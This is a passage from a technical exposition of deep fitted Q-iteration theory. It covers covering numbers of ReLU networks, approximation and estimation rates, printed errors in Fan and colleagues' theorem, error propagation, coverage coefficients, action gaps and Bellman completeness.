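For a network with 4 inputs, five hidden layers of width 100 and δ = 10^(−6), D is about 10^11 and the logarithm is about 67, with 51 coming from D² and 14 from δ. Each weight therefore adds nearly five times the log(1/δ) that a simple parameter count suggests. The amount is this large because the proof allows for a network in which every layer magnifies errors as much as possible, and rounds the weights of such a network to about 18 decimal places. But it grows only with the logarithm of the magnification, so a deep network can be extremely steep without having an unmanageable covering number.

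### Matching lower bounds

A cleverer cover might be much smaller than one that rounds every weight separately. In *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, Ou and Bölcskei rule this out for fully connected networks, up to a constant factor. For width W, depth L and weights of at most B in absolute value, they show that the metric entropy is of order

W²L · log( (W + 1)^L · B^L / δ )

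from above, and also from below when W and L are at least 60. The factor W²L is roughly the number of weights, and the logarithm is again the cost per weight. They also prove tight bounds for sparse networks.

The lower bound is proved by constructing many functions that are far apart. Half of the layers can produce any piecewise linear function with about W²L evenly spaced breakpoints, as long as its heights are tiny. The other half multiply those heights by up to a constant times W · B per layer, so the magnification allowed for in the rounding argument does occur in some networks. At each breakpoint, the number of distinguishable values the function can take therefore has a logarithm of order L · log(WB) + log(1/δ).

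The same bounds hold when distance is the average gap over the unit cube instead of the largest gap (the sup-norm). Using the sup-norm, which the one-step proof requires, therefore increases the bound for these networks by at most a constant factor. That constant may be large, since the explicit constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of nearly three billion, and Ou and Bölcskei did not try to optimise them. Their lower bound also relies on functions with very large values, so it does not show that the bound is tight for Q-networks, whose outputs never exceed V_max.

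### Balancing the two errors

Suppose that the Bellman update of every network in the class is β-smooth in the state. With N · log n weights, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the squared one-step error is at most about

N^(−2β/r) + N/n

The first term falls with N and the second rises. They are equal when N = n^(r/(2β + r)), and the root-mean-square error is then of order

n^(−β/(2β + r))

For β = 2 and r = 4, the two terms are 1/N and N/n. With a million samples, their sum is smallest at N = 1,000, where each term is 0.001. Making N ten times smaller or larger raises the sum from 0.002 to about 0.01. The root-mean-square error falls like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

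No other construction could reach the same accuracy with far fewer weights. If one could, least squares over those smaller networks would have a lower estimation error and learn smooth functions faster than Stone's theorem allows. Schmidt-Hieber uses this contradiction to show that approximating every β-smooth function to within ε requires at least a constant times ε^(−r/β) / (L · log(1/ε)) weights. For networks of logarithmic depth, this matches his construction up to logarithmic factors.

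The calculation allows a fairly wide range of widths and depths, but the number of nonzero weights, s, must have the right order, which depends on the unknown smoothness β. Least squares must also search over all ways of placing those s weights, whereas ordinary training adjusts every weight of a dense network. Kohler and Langer discuss whether sparsity is necessary, as one of three subjects, in *Discussion of "Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function"*.

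### What the logarithms cost

At realistic sample sizes, logarithmic factors can outweigh powers of n. Schmidt-Hieber's bound on the squared error includes a factor of at least log³ n, which is about 2,600 for a million samples. With β = 2 and r = 4, the power of n is 0.001, so the product is about 2.6, which is too large to be informative for a function with values between −1 and 1. He suspects that the logarithms are an artefact of the proof.

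Ou and Bölcskei removed the logarithmic factors for one class of functions, those on the unit interval with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1. The optimal squared error for this class is of order n^(−2/3). The best earlier bound for ReLU networks had an additional factor of log⁶ n, which is about 7 million at a million samples. Ou and Bölcskei's bound matches the optimal rate up to a constant. They say the proof extends to Lipschitz functions of several variables but do not give the details.

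The proof uses fully connected networks of fixed width whose depth L grows like n^(1/6). Their approximation error is of order 1/L², so the squared error is of order n^(−2/3). Their metric entropy is of order L², or n^(1/3), and dividing by n gives the same n^(−2/3). The improvement comes from this approximation result, which needs only weights of at most 1, and from using covering numbers where the earlier proof used the VC-dimension. It does not depend on the new lower bound on covering numbers.

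The number of weights here grows only like n^(1/6), while Schmidt-Hieber's construction needs about n^(1/3) for the same functions. The deeper network needs fewer weights, but each one adds more to the metric entropy because its effect passes through more layers, and the two differences cancel. The metric entropy limits the rate, and the number of weights is a good substitute for it only when the depth grows slowly. Yang and Barron had proved more generally that, for a bounded class of regression functions and under a mild condition, the best possible squared error κ² solves the equation κ² = (metric entropy at scale κ)/n.

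Both improvements concern a single regression. For a method related to deep Q-learning, *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) derives a rate without logarithms when the number of states is finite. Its rate for ReLU networks depends on further assumptions about the network class.

### Functions composed of simpler functions

With β = 2 and r = 100, the root-mean-square error falls like n^(−1/52), so halving it takes 2^52, or about 4.5 × 10^15, times as much data, an example of the curse of dimensionality. Stone's theorem rules out a faster rate that holds for all smooth functions of 100 variables, so a faster rate requires a stronger assumption about the function.

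Schmidt-Hieber assumes that the function is a composition of several steps and each component of a step depends on only a few variables. For example, a function of 100 variables might combine its inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on for seven levels, so that each component has t = 2 variables. A network can approximate each component separately and connect the pieces in the same order. Its total number of weights is the sum over the components, which is still about N · log n, and the accuracy for each component is now N^(−β/t).

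Errors in the early steps pass through the later ones. If a later function has smoothness of at least 1, it multiplies an incoming error by at most a constant. A rougher function can do more damage. The square root, for instance, has smoothness 1/2 and can turn an error of 0.0001 into 0.01. The analysis therefore gives step j an effective smoothness

β*_j = β_j · (product of min(β_ℓ, 1) over all later steps ℓ)

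and the slowest step determines the root-mean-square error:

max over j of n^(−β*_j/(2β*_j + t_j))

In the pairwise example with β = 2 throughout, the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes 8 times as much data. The table compares the three cases at a million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Regression function with β = 2 | Best N | Root-mean-square error | Data needed to halve the error |
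|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, r = 4 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 16 times |
| Smooth, r = 100 | 588,000 | 0.77 | 4.5 × 10^15 times |
| Composition with t = 2 | 100 | 0.01 | 8 times |

An additive model, f₁(x₁) + … + f_r(x_r), allows an even faster rate. Its first step applies a function of one variable to each input. Its second step adds the r results, and because a sum is infinitely smooth, this step does not slow the rate. The rate is n^(−β/(2β + 1)) for any r, although the constants still depend on r.

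Least squares over the whole class finds the structure without its being specified in advance, provided that s has the right order. Some other methods cannot do this. For functions of the form h(x₁ + … + x_r), where h has smoothness α ≤ 1, Schmidt-Hieber proves that estimators built from a standard wavelet basis cannot beat the rate n^(−α/(2α + r)). Networks achieve n^(−α/(2α + 1)) up to logarithmic factors. Bauer and Kohler (2019), in *On Deep Learning as a Remedy for the Curse of Dimensionality*, also show that least squares with multilayer networks can avoid the curse when the function's structure is suitably restricted.

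Functions in practice may not have such a structure. Schmidt-Hieber calls it conceivable that they do in problems where neural networks perform well, but offers no test. The assumption is stronger in Q-learning, where it must hold for the Bellman update of every network in the class.

### Errors in print and a published correction

The main theorem of Fan and colleagues combines these rates with a bound on how errors accumulate over the K regressions. The theorem as printed differs from their proof in two places.

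Each action has its own network, so a cover must list a choice for every action, and the metric entropy is |A| times that of a single network, where |A| is the number of actions. This factor enters the squared error, so the root-mean-square error should contain the square root of |A|, which is 4 when there are 16 actions. The printed theorem has |A| itself, and it also has the full power of log n where the proof gives half that power. The printed bound is therefore true but looser than necessary.

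The other discrepancy matters more to a reader who applies the formula. The theorem sets the effective smoothness of the last step, β*_q, to 1, but in the proof it is β_q, because there is no later step to reduce it. A plain smooth function has only one step, so the printed definition would give a rate of n^(−1/(2 + r)) however smooth the function is. With β = 2 and r = 4, halving the error would then take 64 times as much data instead of 16. Fan and colleagues' example uses the correct rate. Their text also calls the overall rate the fastest of the steps' rates, although their formula correctly takes the slowest.

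*Correction to "Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function"* (Schmidt-Hieber and Vu, 2023) fixes a different problem, in the theorem on compositions. The original proof used the same N and m for every step, with m equal to log₂ n rounded up, so the second term of the approximation bound, N · 2^(−m), is about N/n. This term can exceed N^(−β/t) if later steps are rough enough to reduce an earlier step's effective smoothness to less than half of β. The correction chooses N and m separately for each step and changes the condition on the depth accordingly. The rate and the approximation theorem for a single smooth function stay the same.

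Fan and colleagues avoid this problem by setting m to a large constant times log n, which makes the second term negligible for every step. Their condition on the depth allows the extra layers. The correction also changes the grid spacing in the proof of the covering bound, but not the bound itself.

### Whether the rate is optimal

For β-smooth rewards and transition probabilities, Fan and colleagues state that the rate n^(−β/(2β + r)) is optimal by Stone's theorem and "cannot be further improved". Stone's theorem does prove this for a single regression, and Schmidt-Hieber proves a corresponding lower bound for most compositions. But Fan and colleagues' theorem is about how much reward the final policy loses, and a policy can be good even when its Q-function is inaccurate, as happened after one round of value iteration in the two-action example.

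A lower bound for policies needs an example in which errors lead to wrong actions. Consider a process with two actions in which the next state is uniformly distributed whatever the agent does, so that only the immediate reward matters. Divide the states into cubes of side h. In each cube, flip a coin to decide which action is better, and raise its expected reward above the other's by a smooth bump of height h^β. Narrower bumps are also lower, so the expected rewards stay β-smooth.

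With n noisy observations, each cube receives about n · h^r of them. Detecting a difference of h^β takes about h^(−2β) observations. If h = n^(−1/(2β + r)), the two numbers are about equal, so every method picks the worse action in a sizeable fraction of the cubes. Each mistake loses about h^β in value, which is n^(−β/(2β + r)).

So the exponent is the best possible for the hardest processes, though Stone's theorem alone does not prove it. Counting all nK transitions changes the comparison by at most a logarithmic factor, because K only has to grow like log n. The example does not show whether the bound's dependence on the discount factor or the coverage of the data is the best possible.

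Many processes are easier than this one. Suppose that in every state the best action is better than the others by at least Δ, and that the estimate of Q* has a root-mean-square error of ε. The greedy policy can pick a wrong action only in states where some estimate is off by at least Δ/2. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction 4ε²/Δ² of the sampled state-action pairs have such an error. If the data cover the relevant states and actions, the policy's loss is then of order ε² instead of ε, so the exponent in its convergence rate is twice that of the Q-function.

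Kolomeytsev analyses the cases in between for deep V-learning, which estimates the values of states and uses a predictive model to choose actions. He assumes a margin condition, which limits how often the best two actions are nearly tied. Its exponent α is larger when near-ties are rarer. Under this condition, the error from choosing wrong actions is of order Λ^(1 + α/p), where p specifies the norm in which he measures the resulting error. Λ combines the error in the scores that rank the actions with the drift of the network between target updates. He also constructs an example in which the exponent 1 + α/p cannot be improved.

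## From regression error to policy quality: error propagation and coverage

Each regression in fitted Q-iteration leaves a one-step error, which carries into the targets of the next regression. After K rounds, the agent acts greedily on the last fit. A guarantee about the agent must therefore bound the reward this greedy policy loses because of all K errors combined.

Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, combined regression bounds with an analysis of how average errors, which regression controls, propagate through many rounds on continuous states. Murphy had already published finite-sample bounds for fitted Q-iteration in 2005. Munos and Szepesvári's algorithm estimates a value for each state instead of each state-action pair, and it needs a simulator. In each round it draws N random states, simulates M next states for every action in each of them,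 averages the M outcomes per action, and uses the largest average as the regression target. This maximum is too high on average, so M has to grow with N. In their least-squares bound, halving the estimation error takes 64 times as many simulated transitions, compared with 16 times for an ordinary regression analysed with similar tools. Munos and Szepesvári expected Q-functions to remove the need for these extra transitions. In Fan and colleagues' analysis they do, because one next state per target is enough.

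The bound in the 2008 theorem is the worst approximation error times 2γ/(1 − γ)² and a data-coverage factor, plus a remainder that goes to zero as the amount of data and the number of rounds grow. Fan and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for Q-functions.

### Why average errors are hard to propagate

Suppose every fit stayed within e of the exact Bellman update at every state-action pair. Each round would multiply the old error by γ and add at most e, so the distance from Q* would settle at no more than e · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = e/(1 − γ). The loss from acting greedily on an estimate is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the estimate's largest error, so here it would be at most 2γe/(1 − γ)².

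Least squares limits only the root-mean-square error under the sampling distribution, so it does not provide such an e. An error of 10 on one pair in 10,000 adds at most 0.1 to the root-mean-square error. T is also not a contraction in this norm. For example, a process might have one action and two states, s and u, both of which lead to u. If the sampling distribution gives u a probability of 0.01, an estimate that is wrong by 1 at u and correct at s has a root-mean-square error of 0.1. With γ = 0.9, one exact Bellman update leaves an error of 0.9 at both states, so the root-mean-square error rises ninefold.

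The error grew because the process moves to a state that is rare in the data. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) likewise contrasts the sup-norm, in which error propagation is easy to handle, with a weighted average norm, which requires tracking how each step shifts the distribution of states.

### The error-propagation theorem

Let μ be the distribution of state-action pairs on which we judge the final policy. The policy's loss is the average under μ of the difference between Q* and the Q-function of the policy. Let ε_max be the largest of the K one-step errors. Fan and colleagues prove that

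loss ≤ 2φγ/(1 − γ)² · ε_max + 4γ^(K+1)/(1 − γ)² · R_max

The coverage coefficient φ compares the sampling distribution with the state-action pairs that policies can reach from μ. The second term is the remaining error from the initial guess Q₀.

The proof follows the gap between the exact update and the fit in each round, e_{k+1} = TQ_k − Q_{k+1}. The maximum inside T is an obstacle, because errors do not pass through a nonlinear operator in any simple way. Munos had found a way round it in 2003, for finite state spaces with known dynamics. His technique replaces the maximum with the choices of a fixed policy. For a policy π, let P^π f be the expected value of a function f at the next state-action pair when π picks the next action. The optimal policy π* picks the maximising action for Q*, but not necessarily for Q_k, so TQ_k is at least R + γP^{π*}Q_k. Subtracting this from Q* gives an upper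 bound:

Q* − Q_{k+1} ≤ γP^{π*}(Q* − Q_k) + e_{k+1}

The greedy policy π_k of Q_k gives a lower bound in the same way:

Q* − Q_{k+1} ≥ γP^{π_k}(Q* − Q_k) + e_{k+1}

Both bounds are linear in the errors, so we can apply them repeatedly. The gap from round i then enters the error of the last fit with weight γ^(K−i), averaged over the state-action pairs that some sequence of K − i policies reaches.

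An inaccurate Q_K then leads to wrong actions. The greedy policy π_K satisfies

Q* − Q^{π_K} ≤ γ · (I + γP^{π_K} + γ²(P^{π_K})² + …) · (P^{π*} − P^{π_K})(Q* − Q_K)

where I leaves a function unchanged. The series adds up the mistakes over all the steps in which the agent follows π_K. The difference P^{π*} − P^{π_K} compares the error of Q_K at the optimal action with its error at the chosen action, and bounding the two separately produces the factor 2 in the theorem.

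Combining the two results gives the loss as a sum of one-step gaps, each weighted by γ^m and averaged over pairs that lie m steps from μ. Some of these steps come from rounds of regression and the rest from acting, so up to m combinations give the same total. The sum of m · γ^(m−1) over all m is 1/(1 − γ)², which explains the square in the theorem.

It remains to relate these averages to what least squares controls. Let σ be the sampling distribution and ν the distribution of pairs after m steps. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

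E_ν|e| = E_σ[ (ν/σ) · |e| ] ≤ √( E_σ[(ν/σ)²] ) · ‖e‖

where ν/σ is the ratio of the two densities. The last factor is the one-step error, and the square root becomes part of φ.

The proof derives the theorem's second term by allowing a distance of up to 2V_max between Q₀ and Q*. Fitted Q-iteration usually starts from zero, where the distance is at most V_max, so the term is half as large.

Using the largest one-step error simplifies the theorem but hides a difficulty. The one-step theorem bounds the expected error in each round, which does not directly bound the expected maximum of K random errors. The weighted sum in the proof avoids this problem because its expectation can be taken term by term.

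Because of these weights, early regressions also need less accuracy than late ones. Suppose the one-step error falls like n^(−1/4), the rate for β = 2 and r = 4, and coverage is equally good after any number of steps. At γ = 0.99, each regression's sample could then be γ^0.8 times as large as the next one's. The total over about 1,050 rounds would be only 125 times the final sample, and the first term of the bound would rise by a quarter. Kolomeytsev derives optimal allocations of this kind for deep V-learning with episodes of at most H steps. In that setting, only the H − 1 most recent updates affect the loss, and the initial error disappears after H − 1 updates.

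### The coverage coefficient

Start from μ, let the agent follow any sequence of m policies, and compare the resulting distribution ν with σ. Fan and colleagues define κ(m) as the largest value of √(E_σ[(ν/σ)²]) over all such sequences. The coverage coefficient φ is then any finite bound on

(1 − γ)² · Σ m · γ^(m−1) · κ(m)

where the sum runs over m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The weights add up to 1, so φ is essentially a weighted average of κ(m). The average m under these weights is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 199 at γ = 0.99. The data must therefore cover what policies can reach after hundreds of steps.

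A density ratio averages 1 under σ, so its root mean square is at least 1. With several actions, κ(m) is even larger, because in every state some action makes up at most 1/|A| of the data, and the definition of κ(m) includes a policy that always chooses that action. Both κ(m), for every m, and φ are therefore at least √|A|. For the pole-balancing task, which has three actions, φ is at least 1.73. The one-step error contains another factor of √|A|, so the bound on the loss grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

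As an example of poor coverage, suppose that a policy can reach a particular state-action pair with probability 1 after one step, and that this pair makes up a fraction q of the data. Then κ(1) is at least 1/√q, which is 10 for q = 0.01 and 100 for q = 0.0001. If q = 0, κ(1) is infinite. No method could do better in that case without further assumptions, because two processes that differ only in this pair's reward would produce identical data.

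When states are continuous, the coefficients are often infinite. If an action moves the agent to exactly 0.5, and σ has a density on the unit interval, then σ gives that point probability zero and the coefficient is infinite. Yet Fan and colleagues point out that deterministic transitions can satisfy their smoothness assumption. A process can therefore be easy to handle in the regression part of the theory even though the propagation part doesn't cover it.

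φ can also be infinite when every κ(m) is finite. Consider a process with one action that halves the state, from x to x/2, and let μ and σ be uniform on the unit interval. After m steps the state is uniform between 0 and 2^(−m), where its density is 2^m, so κ(m) = 2^(m/2). The terms of the sum grow like (γ · √2)^m, and φ is infinite unless γ is below 0.71. Nothing about this process seems difficult. But the states near 0 matter to every trajectory, and uniform sampling rarely visits them. Concentrating the samples heavily near 0 would make φ finite again.

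This example also contradicts a published claim about a similar coefficient, which Munos and Szepesvári define from c(m), the largest density ratio after m steps. They call the long-run growth rate of log c(m) per step the top-Lyapunov exponent, and write that the coefficient is finite when this exponent is finite. Fan and colleagues repeat the claim, as does *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). The halving process has a finite exponent, log 2, but Munos and Szepesvári's 2008 coefficient is infinite for every γ of at least 1/2. Their next calculation gives the correct condition, that the exponent must be below log(1/γ).

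Noise in the transitions improves coverage. Munos and Szepesvári show that if no transition distribution has a density above C relative to the sampling distribution, then c(m) is at most C for every m. Under this condition, they also bound the loss at the worst state, although the regression controls only an average error. C can be large in high dimensions. If the next state is uniform over a cube with sides of 0.1, its density relative to uniform sampling is 10^r. The root-mean-square ratio can then reach 10^(r/2), or 100 when r = 4, before the factor for actions. So the number of state variables can affect the bound through both the rate of each regression and φ.

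### Weaker notions of coverage

The definition of φ considers every sequence of policies because the greedy policies that the algorithm will produce are not known in advance. Some algorithms need a weaker coverage condition. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) compares the coverage constants of several methods and finds that conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford proposed in 2002, has the best one. That constant depends only on how well an input distribution matches the states that the optimal policy visits, and an expert may be able to supply a distribution that matches them well. For example, recordings of skilled drivers would give a reasonable idea of which states a good driving policy visits.

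Another approach looks at the errors that the fitted functions can actually make. For evaluating a given policy, *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) uses the ratio

‖f − Tf‖²_policy / ‖f − Tf‖²_data

maximised over the functions f in the class, where T is the Bellman operator for that policy. The numerator averages over the pairs that the policy visits, and the denominator over the data. In the halving process, suppose that the reward is proportional to x and the class contains only the functions θx. Then every Bellman error is also proportional to x and shrinks towards 0, where the trajectories gather. The ratio is below 1, while φ is infinite for γ = 0.99. A class of large networks gains less from this definition, because it can contain functions with large errors confined to the neighbourhood of 0.

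Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, need such a definition because their actions are whole curves, such as the trajectory of a robot arm. Random curves have no ordinary probability density, so the usual density ratios are unavailable. They assume that the data distinguish the relevant errors in the Q-function and that the policy selects smooth curves. An error of size e on the data then becomes an error of order e^ϑ at the selected actions, with ϑ between 0 and 1. In one example, ϑ is 8/9 and the loss of the learned policy falls like n^(−2/9), up to logarithms, where n is the number of transitions, even though the policy's actions all lie a positive distance from every action in the data.

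Coverage does not remove the need for a suitable function class, since some lower bounds hold even when coverage is good.

### The bound at γ = 0.99

Many deep Q-learning agents use a discount factor of about 0.99. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier 2γ/(1 − γ)² is 19,800. Both Q* and the policy's Q-function lie between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so the loss cannot exceed 200 R_max. Even with φ = 1, the theorem improves on this limit only if the one-step error is below 200/19,800, or about 0.01 R_max. With three actions, φ is at least 1.73, so the threshold is at most about 0.006 R_max.

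In the example of a network with 1,000 weights and a million samples, the estimation error was about 0.12 · V_max before constants, or 12 R_max, which is roughly 1,200 times the threshold for φ = 1. By the same calculation, reaching that threshold would take about 2.8 trillion transitions in each regression, even with no approximation error.

The second term falls below R_max after about 1,050 rounds, or about 70 fewer if Q₀ is zero. Each round needs a fresh sample.

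| γ | Multiplier 2γ/(1 − γ)² | Largest possible loss | One-step error needed for an informative bound, φ = 1 | Rounds until the second term is below R_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 180 | 20 R_max | 0.11 R_max | 56 |
| 0.99 | 19,800 | 200 R_max | 0.010 R_max | 1,054 |
| 0.999 | 1,998,000 | 2,000 R_max | 0.0010 R_max | 15,194 |

In general, the one-step error must be below (1 − γ)/γ · R_max. Values grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so this limit is about (1 − γ)² · V_max.

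The theorem shows that small one-step errors are sufficient for a good policy, but they are not necessary, and the bound can be far too pessimistic for a particular agent. Suppose R_max = 1 and every fit exceeds the exact update by 1 at every state-action pair. At γ = 0.99, the estimates end up about 100 too high, but the error is the same for all actions, so the greedy policy is optimal. Its loss is zero, while the first term of the bound is at least 19,800. The loss would come close to the bound only if the fits consistently underestimated the optimal actions and overestimated the chosen ones from round to round.

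### Coverage when the agent collects its own data

Fan and colleagues take the sampling distribution as given, but in DQN it comes from ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε.

Suppose an agent in a corridor has to choose "forward" ten times in a row to collect a large reward. The other action pays a tiny reward and returns the agent to the start. Early in training, the greedy action is to take the tiny reward. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent moves forward with probability 0.05, so it reaches the end with probability 0.05^10, or about once in 10 trillion attempts. The end of the corridor makes up an even smaller fraction of the data, so κ(10) is at least 3.2 million when μ puts the agent at the start. At γ = 0.99, this term alone makes φ at least 2,900. An agent acting purely at random would reach the end about once in 1,000 attempts, but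 each extra step in the corridor would halve that chance.

In *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ε-Greedy Exploration*, Liu, Viano and Cevher (2022) analyse an agent that learns from such data. They measure regret, the total reward lost over T episodes. For Q-functions in Besov spaces, which generalise Hölder smoothness, they prove that regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. This holds if the network's depth is of order log T and its width is of order T^(r/(2β + r)), up to logarithmic factors. With β = 2 and r = 4, the width is about 1,000 for a million episodes. The exponent r/(2β + r) also balances the two errors in a single regression.

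Their analysis uses an average over the distributions that the agent generates instead of a fixed sampling distribution, and treats the temporal-difference error as a prediction error on dependent data. The corridor shows that any such worst-case guarantee for ε-greedy exploration must include a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode, unless an assumption rules out processes like the corridor.

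Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks with ε-Greedy Exploration*, study DQN with a target network, experience replay and a decreasing ε. They prove that the estimates converge geometrically to Q* from starting points within a certain region. A larger ε widens the region but slows convergence. The condition on the starting point partly replaces a coverage assumption, because an agent whose estimates are already close to Q* tends to visit the states that matter. In the corridor, a network with random initial weights would usually start too far from Q* to benefit from this.

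Exploration also biases methods that estimate state values. Kolomeytsev notes that in deep V-learning the target depends on the action the agent took, so its mean is an average over the agent's behaviour, including its random actions, rather than the value of the best action. His bound includes a separate term for this bias. Q-learning avoids the bias because the action is an input to the regression.

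### When a gap between actions reduces the loss

The propagation theorem treats every error in the Q-function as a possible loss of reward. But errors smaller than half the gap between the values of the best two actions cannot change the agent's choice. This is why a minimum gap in every state can double the exponent of the convergence rate.

The gap between the values of the best two actions is usually small in some states. In a one-decision example, the state x is uniform on the unit interval and the true values of two actions differ by |x − 1/2|, with the better action changing at x = 1/2. If each estimate is off by at most ε, the estimated switching point can move by at most 2ε. If it moves that far, the agent chooses wrongly on an interval of length 2ε and loses ε on average there, so its expected loss is 2ε². With ε = 0.01, the expected loss is 0.0002, while the general bound of 2ε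 for one decision gives 0.02.

Formally, the margin condition requires the probability that the gap is at most t to be no more than a constant times t^α. In the example, this probability is 2t, so α = 1. Over many steps, the policy's loss is the discounted sum of the differences in value between the best action and the chosen one. Each difference is at most 2ε and can be positive only in states where the gap is at most 2ε. If the margin condition holds for the states that the policy visits, the loss is at most of order ε^(1+α)/(1 − γ).

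Farahmand (2011) proved a bound with this exponent in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* to explain why agents often perform well while their value estimates are still poor. Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combined the idea with pointwise error bounds for fitted Q-iteration. With linear functions, the loss can fall like 1/n instead of 1/√n, and with a finite table it can fall exponentially in n.

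The gain in Kolomeytsev's exponent, 1 + α/p, depends on the coverage assumption through p. If the assumption limits only the root-mean-square density ratio, as Fan and colleagues' does, the analysis has to use the root-mean-square norm for the action errors, so p = 2. If it limits the largest ratio, as Munos and Szepesvári's does, then p = 1. For α = 1, the exponent is 1.5 when p = 2 and 2 when p = 1. The bound on policy loss therefore shrinks faster under stronger coverage as the gap error approaches zero.

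In his bound, the faster rate applies only to the error from choosing actions, and the regression error keeps its ordinary rate. He also constructs a case in which errors in the scores used to rank actions keep the loss bounded away from zero.

Long horizons tend to make the gaps small compared with the values. Suppose the best action has a value of 100 and the alternative delays it by one step without reward. With γ = 0.99, the alternative is worth 99, so the gap is 1. Both estimates must then be accurate to within 0.5 to guarantee the right choice.

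## Smooth targets and Bellman completeness

The propagation theorem limits the effect of one-step errors but does not show that those errors are small. A fit can be close to TQ only if the class contains a function close to TQ, and Q could be any function that an earlier regression produced. Analyses of fitted Q-iteration therefore usually assume that for every function f in the class, the class also contains Tf, exactly or approximately. This condition is called Bellman completeness.

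The inherent Bellman error measures how far a class falls short of completeness. It is the largest distance between Tf and the class, over all f in the class. If the distance is the root mean square, the square of this error is the term ω in the one-step theorem. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) studies agents that maximise average reward per step, without discounting. Its one-step bound also contains the inherent Bellman error, as a separate term from the one with sup-norm covering numbers.

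### Completeness and realizability

Ordinary regression only needs the class to contain the unknown function. The corresponding condition here is realizability, which means that the class contains Q*. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding functions to a class never destroys realizability but can destroy completeness, because the class must also contain Tf for every new function f. For example, if all rewards are zero, the class containing only the zero function is complete. If we add the constant function 1, the class must also contain the constants γ, γ², γ³ and so on to remain complete. A larger network can therefore have a larger inherent Bellman error.

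Some processes avoid this problem. Jiang and Xie give the example of a low-rank process, in which the probability of moving to s′ is a sum of products φ_j(s, a) · ψ_j(s′) and the expected reward is a weighted sum of the φ_j. The average of any function over the next state is then also a weighted sum of the φ_j, and so is Tf for every f. The class of all such sums is therefore complete, and this follows from the process rather than from a careful choice of class. Smooth transition densities have a similar effect.

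### How random transitions smooth the targets

Fan and colleagues assume that for every network f in the class and every action, Tf is a β-smooth function of the state or a composition of smooth functions. The class can then approximate every target, so it is approximately complete. To see when this holds, write p(s′ | s, a) for the probability density of the next state:

(Tf)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · ∫ ( max over a′ of f(s′, a′) ) · p(s′ | s, a) ds′

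The current state s appears in Tf only through R and p, so differentiating Tf with respect to s never requires differentiating f. Kinks, steep slopes or even jumps in f therefore don't make Tf less smooth. If R and p are β-smooth in s with constant H, then Tf is β-smooth with constant at most H · (1 + V_max), because f never exceeds V_max. This constant is the same for every network, however large. The inherent Bellman error is therefore at most the class's worst-case error in approximating functions with this smoothness. Adding functions to the class can lower this bound but cannot raise it, although the inherent Bellman error itself may still increase within the bound.

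Suppose, for example, that the state is a single number and each action adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation τ. Let the maximum of f over actions jump from 0 to 10 at s′ = 0.5. If we ignore the ends of the unit interval, the expected value of this maximum at the next state rises gradually from 0 to 10 as s increases. The slope is at most 4/τ, which is 40 for τ = 0.1 and 400 for τ = 0.01.

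The constant H hides this dependence on the noise. The smoothness constant of the averaged function grows like τ^(−β). If we carry this factor through the balance between approximation and estimation error, the root-mean-square one-step error is of order

(n · τ^r)^(−β/(2β + r))

A cube whose side equals the noise scale τ contains roughly n · τ^r samples. With r = 4 and a million samples, this is 100 for τ = 0.1 but only 0.01 for τ = 0.01, so at the smaller noise scale the smoothness of the targets gives no useful guarantee.

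Random transitions can also produce the compositions that lead to faster rates. Suppose the distribution of the next state depends on 100 state variables only through two features. Then for every f, Tf is the reward plus a function of those two features. If that function is smooth, and the reward and the features are built from smooth functions of a few variables, then Tf has the required structure for every network f in the class.

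### Diffusions with short time steps

Qi (2026), in *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces*, models continuous control as a diffusion with random noise in every direction, where the agent holds each action for a time step Δt. The Bellman update takes the maximum over actions at the end of the step, which can create kinks, and then averages over the system's possible next states, which removes them. Qi proves that if a function has a bounded slope in the state, its update is β-smooth in the state for some β between 2 and 3. The update is only Lipschitz in the action, because the noise does not blur the action.

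The gain weakens as the time step shrinks. Over a step of length Δt, the noise spreads the state by about √Δt, and the smoothness constant grows like Δt^(−(β−1)/2). With β = 2.5, reducing Δt from 0.1 to 0.001 increases the constant about 32 times. If the original function is only bounded, the exponent is β/2 and the factor is about 316. The bounded case is more relevant to large networks, because their slopes can be extreme. Qi's abstract mentions bounded input functions, but the theorem covers only those with a bounded slope.

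Qi also estimates the metric entropy of the resulting targets, as functions of the state, at accuracy δ:

( Δt^(−(β−1)/2) / δ )^(r/β)

With r = 4, β = 2.5 and Δt = δ = 0.01, this is about 400,000, ignoring constants, compared with 100 million for general Lipschitz functions. The actions can cancel this reduction, because Qi's bound on the network's width includes a term that grows by a factor of order 1/(δ · Δt) with each action variable. At the same accuracy and time step, the term is 10,000 for one action variable and 100 million for two. The theorems describe exact Bellman updates of a known system, so they do not include the error from learning from samples.

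### Deterministic transitions

If the next state is a fixed function h(s, a), there is no averaging over next states:

(Tf)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of f(h(s, a), a′)

Fan and colleagues argue that their assumption can hold here too. A ReLU network is Lipschitz, and so is the maximum of several Lipschitz functions. Therefore, if R and h are compositions of smooth functions, Tf is also such a composition.

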